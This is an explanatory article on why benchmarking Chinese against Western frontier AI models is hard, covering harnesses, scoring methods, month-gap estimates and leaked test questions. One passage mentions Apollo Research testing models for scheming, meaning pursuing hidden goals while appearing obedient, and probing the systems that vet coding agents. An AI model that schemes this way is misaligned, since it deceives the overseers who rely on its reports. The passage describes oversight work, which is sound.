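# Comparing Chinese and Western frontier AI models: why fair benchmarking is hard and why some evaluators hold back

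## What is being compared, and what would make it fair?

Governments, research groups and companies regularly test Chinese and Western AI models against one another and publish scores, rankings or estimates of how far one side trails the other. Most of these comparisons cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In 2026, published results ranged from near parity to a Chinese lag of eight months or more, sometimes for the same model.

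The size of the gap matters to policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, reports that people in Washington want a larger lead over China before they accept slower AI development at home, but that none of them could say how large. Test scores bear only on the abilities of Chinese models, which Qian argues the debate lumps together with China's supply of engineers and electricity and the commercial spread of its products.

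### Tests and harnesses

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks resemble exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Others set practical tasks, such as PortBench, in which a model has to rebuild a command-line program in another programming language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing unit, built PortBench and used it, along with GPQA-Diamond and seven other benchmarks, to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

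Developers train their models on text from the internet, so the training data may include any question published online. Evaluators call this contamination. To avoid it, some use private benchmarks, such as PortBench, whose questions they don't publish. ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has a "semi-private" set, which according to CAISI means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks.

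A model by itself takes in text and puts out text. Before it can repair a program, someone has to give it tools, write its standing instructions, feed the results of each step back to it and decide when it must stop. This setup is called the harness, and it includes the limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A published score therefore describes a model and a harness together. CAISI allowed a million tokens, on a weighted count, for PortBench and for its hacking tasks, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software bugs. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks this is probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budget.

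### Open and closed, Chinese and Western

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set by training, and a large model has trillions of them. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's service. "Open source" usually means only that the weights are published. People's Daily Online, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), wrote that for AI models the term refers primarily to open weights, and Blankvoort (2025), in *The Chinese-Western divide in AI*, found the real openness of the Chinese start-ups' models "rather disappointing".

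Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026. ITHome reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too much for a single home computer. Most people who want to use such a model will buy access from an inference provider, a company that runs it on its own machines.

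In December 2026 the leading Western models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series. All are American and closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads most lists of Chinese models, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Tencent's Hy4, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and MiniMax's M4 are recent rivals. According to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, MiniMax's founder rated M4 at 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power.

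| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | Qwen4-Max |
| Western | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 |

People often treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as one category and "Western" and "closed" as another. The exceptions are in the table's two thinner cells, closed Chinese models and open-weight Western ones. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it had released those of earlier flagships (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in November (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). The American lab Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small as a closed model the same month but promised to publish the weights, which would make it the best open-weight model from outside China,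 according to Artificial Analysis (2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*).

This confusion affects published figures. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and ranks them on an Intelligence Index, announced that the "open weights gap" had grown from 3 points to 12. The 12 points separated Claude Opus 5.5, an American closed model, from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, so the figure could also be read as China's lag. It was not quite an open-weight gap, because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights. The best model with released weights was 26 points behind Claude.

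Price is a separate comparison, and a buyer might reasonably care more about it than about which model performs best. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged closest in ability and cost, on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Who does the testing

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Commerce Department. It runs open-weight models on cloud machines it controls and combines their results across five fields, from hacking to mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concentrates on dangerous abilities and safeguards. In July the two governments published a joint test of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,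 study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the study did not name.

Epoch AI, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation are non-profits. Philanthropic grants provide most of Epoch AI's funding, though OpenAI paid for the writing of FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known mathematics test. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, and Qian notes that China has consistently trailed on it. METR takes donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations. It measures how long a task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The ARC Prize Foundation, which donors also support, sets puzzles whose rule the solver has to infer from a few examples.

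Artificial Analysis is a business that sells subscriptions and commissioned testing. Its index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four groups that count equally: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Arena, a venture-funded company that grew out of a Berkeley project and sells evaluations to developers, ranks models by popular vote. Users see two anonymous answers to their own question and pick the one they prefer. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) warns that the results reflect taste rather than ability. In the week to 15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general list and the highest Chinese model ranked 20th. On the video generation list, models from ByteDance and Alibaba ranked sixth, seventh and eighth.

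China's own evaluators include OpenCompass, a project of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that publishes testing software and leaderboards, and SuperCLUE, which describes itself as an "independent, 3rd-party" evaluator (quoted in Cheung, *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, 2024). SuperCLUE's November 2026 round tested 19 models on five kinds of task, including agentic coding, handling very long documents and avoiding invented facts. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 73.62 points, GPT-6.1 Sol second with 71.76, and Kimi K3.1 Pro as the highest-scoring Chinese model with 61.46.

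Some evaluators are also oversight vendors, organisations that supply AI evaluation, auditing or monitoring to others, whether for a fee or as a non-profit. METR is one, and Apollo Research is a more commercial example. Apollo tests frontier models before release for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing obedient, and it offers Watcher, software that monitors AI agents inside companies. It has also run trials with Anthropic and with OpenAI to probe the systems those companies use to vet their coding agents' actions. Apollo has studied at least one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, but it works most closely with American developers, and any ranking it published would compare their products with Chinese rivals.

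### Conditions of a fair comparison

Six conditions would make a comparison between the two groups fair, and the evaluators meet them to different degrees.

Neither side should have seen the questions before the test. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it now uses private questions or withheld answers. Private questions can still leak to one side more than the other. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without showing anyone the questions, but it has to send them to Anthropic or OpenAI to test their closed models. American companies therefore often have the best chance of seeing private questions.

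Evaluators should put the same effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, for every model they compare. Settings alone can reverse a ranking. On the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The harness, or agent software, can do the same. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot's launch table put Kimi slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5, at 65.7 to 66.4, whereas Artificial Analysis had Kimi ahead of every other model, at 67%. Franzen (2026) points out in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot combined its own test results with scores that others had reported, using different agent software, so its table was not a controlled trial.

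Equal effort has no obvious definition. CAISI gives every model the same harness and token budget, which makes the scores comparable but may suit some models better than others. An evaluator could instead give each model the harness that suits it best, but the result would then depend on how well the evaluator knows each model.

The model under test should be the model that users get. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The same policy lets developers try several unnamed variants in private first, so a developer that tries many can release one that scored best partly by luck. To guard against this, Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. With open-weight models, the mismatch between the tested model and the one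 users get tends to arise after release, because inference providers may compress the weights or change the settings. CAISI checked its own installation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score.

A test should measure the same thing in Chinese and in English. Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, describes its index as primarily English-language and reports multilingual performance separately. A translated question can be harder for one group of models than for another of equal overall ability, which statisticians call differential item functioning. The two sides may also disagree on the right answers to questions about safety and politics.

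Scores also need a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched and 46 a few days later, because Artificial Analysis had replaced the tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) cited scores of 47 for Kimi and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but neither can be compared with the original 55. CAISI handles the problem by estimating models' abilities and tasks' difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions.

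The evaluator should have no stake in the result, which may be the hardest condition to meet. CAISI belongs to a government that restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Arena and Artificial Analysis sell services to the industry they rank, and developers publish launch tables to promote their own models. Some procedures can limit bias. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had results, so it could not drop any that produced unwelcome scores, although it still chose the list. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check its calculations. Results that go against an evaluator's likely bias also deserve extra weight. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, placed two American models above every Chinese one in November, and Artificial Analysis, a Western company, reported Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

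## How do test scores become a claim about months behind?

To turn test scores into a claim such as "China is eight months behind," analysts put the results of different tests on one scale, then convert a distance on that scale into time. They use different methods for both steps and do not always compare the same models, so the estimates published in 2026 conflict.

Two well-known estimates of the gap are percentages. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), bases its figure on Arena's ratings. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, based its figure on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

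Most other estimates are in months. CAISI and Epoch AI each combined many tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used METR's task-length measurements, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

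| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Best Chinese and best American model, Arena votes | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January, many tests | 4 months on average |
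| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | The Business Times, on Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and best American model, LiveBench | 3% |
| Autumn 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Four of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they are not strictly estimates of China's lag.

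Prominent people have given both smaller and larger numbers. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Zhang and Amodei each belong to one side of the competition.

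### Percentages

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it predicts how often voters will prefer one model's answer to the other's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point difference, Claude would win about 56% of the votes between them, leaving ties aside (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56).

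Stanford HAI reported this 39-point lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. The percentage is a poor way to show the lead because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing any prediction, and the same lead would then be 8.4%. Stanford HAI was still right that the two models were close on Arena, since a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of votes. In May 2023, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, or "15.2%", which meant winning about 73% of votes.

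Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap depends on how it is calculated, and heavily on the test. LiveBench scores run up to 100 with a meaningful zero, so a ratio makes some sense. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, which is about 3% apart, but DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points (18.9 against 16.6). Three weeks later Artificial Analysis published its rebuilt index, on which the same DeepSeek model scored 32 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). That is a gap of 45% by Bloomberg's method.

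### Item response theory

CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory (IRT) instead of percentages. IRT is a method from exam statistics that, applied here, puts model ability and test difficulty on one scale.

CAISI starts with a grid that has a row for each model and a column for each task, and marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then assumes that every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

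pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 27% of the time when its ability is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because tasks that several models have attempted connect their results.

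In the last step, CAISI rescales the scores so that a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is again arbitrary. In its May evaluation, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

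Because V4 Pro's odds of solving a task are 14 times lower than GPT-5.5's, the two models will look similar on an easy test and far apart on a hard one. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 88% of the time. Its chance falls to 39% on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, and to 7% on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the factor of 14 could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

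Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), works with whole benchmarks, of which Epoch AI currently combines 41. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Besides a difficulty D, each benchmark b has a slope α, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is model m's capability, its ECI score. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. CAISI's formula has no slope, so it treats every task as equally informative. CAISI says it chose that variant because it is simple and predicts results well.

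Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it warns that a score means nothing by itself. It also refits the whole model whenever new results arrive, so old scores change. DeepSeek V3.2 had 144.6 points in the data Epoch AI used for its seven-month estimate and 146.5 in the data it published the following May.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

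CAISI published scores on nine benchmarks, of which ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench are not public. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from part of the tasks) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
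| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| | Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

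V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The overall comparison therefore depends heavily on how much those three count. CAISI gave each of its five fields the same weight and divided it equally among the field's benchmarks. Applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, this rule gives ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the total, because it is the only test of abstract reasoning, and each mathematics test a fifteenth. The three benchmarks with the large gaps make up half the weight.

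Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but another reasonable choice would have produced a different lag. DeepSeek's own technical report, using benchmarks the company chose for the launch, put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Critics had two main complaints about CAISI's report. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also noted that CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady. Part of that difference may come from the scales, since CAISI's has no upper limit, while an index capped at 100 narrows the gaps between the strongest models.

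The other complaint is that nobody outside CAISI can check a private test. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, which answers the suspicion that it dropped benchmarks on which V4 Pro did well. But outsiders still can't inspect PortBench's tasks or see whether the scoring was fair, and in May CAISI had not yet published the detailed description it promised. PortBench is only one of the three benchmarks with large gaps, though. Of the other two, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and CAISI took the hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University runs.

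### One ability or several?

The IRT formula gives each model a single ability number and uses it to predict the model's results on every task. In CAISI's variant, two models that attempt the same tasks and have the same weighted total of solved tasks get the same ability number, even if they solved different tasks.

The assumption fails where there is differential item functioning. A word problem in mathematics, for example, may be harder for pupils who are still learning the language. The effect amounts to an extra term in the formula that applies to one group only:

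p = σ(θ − δ − γ)

If γ is zero for every question, the two groups differ only in ability. If γ is large for some questions, the measured gap depends on how many of those questions the test includes, and no single number describes the gap correctly.

In CAISI's table, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini had similar combined scores, 800 and 749, with overlapping margins of error. Under the formula, V4 Pro should have about 1.3 times the odds of success on every task. The two tied on hacking and on FrontierScience, but V4 Pro scored 97% to 90% on the OTIS-AIME mathematics test, which is about 3.6 times the odds. Claude Opus 4.6's combined score was 199 points higher than V4 Pro's, which should give it about three times the odds on every task, yet V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics.

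Some of those differences are only a point or two and may be noise. Comparing two models also can't establish a general difference between Chinese and American models. A proper test would match many Chinese and American models of equal overall ability and look for tasks on which one group consistently scores lower. CAISI published no such test with its V4 Pro results. If the pattern does hold for Chinese models in general, explanations could include that Chinese developers concentrate their training on mathematics, or that public mathematics questions leaked into the training data. Either way, the eight-month figure is an average over fields in which V4 Pro's lag ranged from almost nothing to considerably more than eight months.

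The problem is worse when a model has taken few tests. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about turning software flaws into working attacks. The other models' estimates used more tasks and more kinds of hacking. IRT can produce an estimate from one benchmark, and the two institutes reported a wider margin of error for Kimi. But that margin assumes that exploit development is as hard for Kimi, relative to other hacking tasks, as it is for the other models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi was well behind on both tests, and neither institute converted the results into months.

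### From points to months

A lag in months needs a definition as well as a scale. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most people mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

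Even the backward-looking gap is awkward to measure, because companies release models every few weeks or months and two models rarely have exactly the same score. Analysts deal with this in three ways.

One method is to find the older Western model with the most similar results and count the months between the two releases. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when it was new. These comparisons produce the range of four to seven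 months. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

When none of the leader's models closely matches the follower's score, an analyst can compare the follower with the leader's models that scored just below and just above it. The two comparisons give a range for the lag, with the older model setting the longer end.

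The second way is to draw a trend line through each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI did this with 35 models and 16 benchmarks and found that the American line "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Trend lines reduce the effect of release timing, but they hide sudden jumps. They also need a scale that works over several years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure every past model with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

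The third way is to pick a capability level and compare when each side reaches it. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts eight to 12 hours, and that open-weight models reached the same level about four months later. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla also calculated that the length of tasks models could handle doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01 puts the general doubling time for software tasks at about four months. If closed models improve at that rate, the gap barely closes, so a small change in a growth rate that nobody knows precisely can change the forecast from parity to a permanent lag.

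Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. But the report's figure of 4.4 months is close to the four months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models on the ECI between January and May.

Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. The four-month lag Epoch AI reported corresponded to an average gap of 8 ECI points. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. The number of months that 8 points represent depends on which models count as the frontier and how quickly they were improving at the time.

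The gap also depends on whether models are dated from their launch or from when they became available inside their companies. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to selected users on 7 April 2026, but its staff had had access to a version since 24 February. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to China's forward-looking gap. scaling01 used the launch date because nobody knows the internal dates for most other models. Using internal dates for every model could move the estimates in either direction, since Chinese developers also test their models privately before release.

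### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its launch material had Kimi beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. On Artificial Analysis's index Kimi came third, behind only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. scaling01, an analyst who writes under that name, then calculated its backward-looking lag on two indexes with the same methods:

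| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket between nearest American models | 1.22 to 1.61 months | 4.37 to 5.29 months |
| Best estimate within the bracket | 1.48 months | 5.27 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 2.89 months | 6.08 months |
| Forecast from the trend lines | China overtakes in late 2027 | China never catches up |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Dividing each model's age in days by the length of an average month gives the figures in the first row.

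So the difference comes almost entirely from where each index placed Kimi. By scaling01's count, agent work and short coding problems, which were Kimi's strengths, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. The ECI gives more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks, and on the mathematics test FrontierMath, Kimi was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability and reads the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems fair. If so, a company choosing a coding assistant in July had good reason to think of Kimi as six weeks behind, while someone worried about scientific research had good reason to say five months.

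Both figures are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi, so scaling01 calculated one from the results then available, some of them Moonshot's own. The score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The bottom of that interval matches models from December 2025 in the scores Epoch AI had published in May, and the top matches GPT-5.5, from late April 2026. The uncertainty in Kimi's score alone therefore allows a lag of about three to seven months.

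The forward-looking gap was longer. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview either, and scaling01 estimated 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched the model, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone reach it after about eight and a half months. The backward-looking gap does not reflect Mythos Preview, because Kimi scored far below it. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the backward-looking gap stays the same until the follower gets close, so a reader who sees only that figure will miss the jump. UK AISI gave a similar warning about its own estimate, which covered the period up to February 2026. It said it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the later advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

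### The autumn figures

The forecast that China would overtake in late 2027 depended on an index that Artificial Analysis replaced in October. On the new index, which gives agent tasks more weight, the gap grew from 12 points at launch to 18 by late November, when Ahmed wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The change of tests can't explain this growth, because both gaps were measured on the new index, about a month apart. Anthropic had released a new model in that time and Moonshot had not, and trend lines are meant to smooth out such chance differences in release timing.

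Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months in hacking, which is at the long end of the range UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 in the summer. This doesn't show that the lag grew, because Barry used a hacking version of the ECI, while UK AISI matched models on its own tasks.

Artificial Analysis has since accepted that one index cannot both compare today's models and track how abilities change over time. Alongside the new version of its main index, it launched a separate Progress Index to track change. The Progress Index places major language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale and borrows its method from the ECI, ITHome reported. An estimate in months requires this kind of measurement over time.

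## Do leaked test questions flatter one side?

Leaked test questions raise scores on both sides. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that public tests inflate Chinese models' scores somewhat more, because they trail Western models by longer on private tests than on public ones and, in one comparison, lost more points on fresh questions. But leaks are only one possible explanation, and no study has separated them from the others. Private tests aren't always fully private either, since OpenAI had access to many of the questions in one of the best known.

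### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to leak into training data is through web crawls, because many sites carry copies of popular benchmarks. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and judged 13.8% contaminated. The share was two thirds in philosophy. They estimated that the leaks added three to five percentage points to accuracy, depending on the field.

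Developers also make mistakes when they assemble training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, appeared word for word in a training set for Olmo 3, an American model. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error. Outsiders could catch it only because Olmo's training data is public, which is rare.

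Training examples that set the same problem as a test question in completely different words are harder to catch, because developers' usual filters look for shared wording. For example, MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's training data contains a different program that does the same job. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of that data for passages with similar meaning, then had another AI model judge the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. All the filters they tried, including ones OpenAI and Anthropic have described, together removed 11% of the CodeForces equivalents and less than 1% of the MBPP ones.

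A developer can raise its score without the test questions by training on tasks that resemble them, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Spiesberger and colleagues measured how far this kind of training carries over by training Olmo 3 on exact or rewritten copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half Olmo had not seen. It stayed flat on a separate test of detective puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo's score there was close to guessing.

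The researchers then reduced the share of equivalent items to the rate found in Olmo's own data, about four in every 10,000. Scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points, both in the American model Olmo 3 and in Alibaba's Chinese models Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The experiment can't show which developers' training data contains more of these tasks.

A developer can also make its model look better without any leak, by choosing which results to publish. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker on several tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report.

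### How researchers look for leaks

When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to infer leaks from its behaviour, for example by checking whether it can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study from the Shanghai research group GAIR, tried this on four base models, which have been trained on bulk text but not yet taught to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the answers. One reproduced a misspelling from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it along with the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every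 leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Developer | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After adjustment for leaked problems, ERNIE went from first place to last, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. The adjusted scores are too harsh as estimates of ability, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. However, the strict matching rule misses paraphrased copies, which makes the scores too lenient.

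All four models are Chinese, so the study can't show whether leaked test questions are more common in Chinese models than in American ones. It does show large differences among the four. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't run the same check on them, which makes mistakes easier to find in models from developers that publish more of their work.

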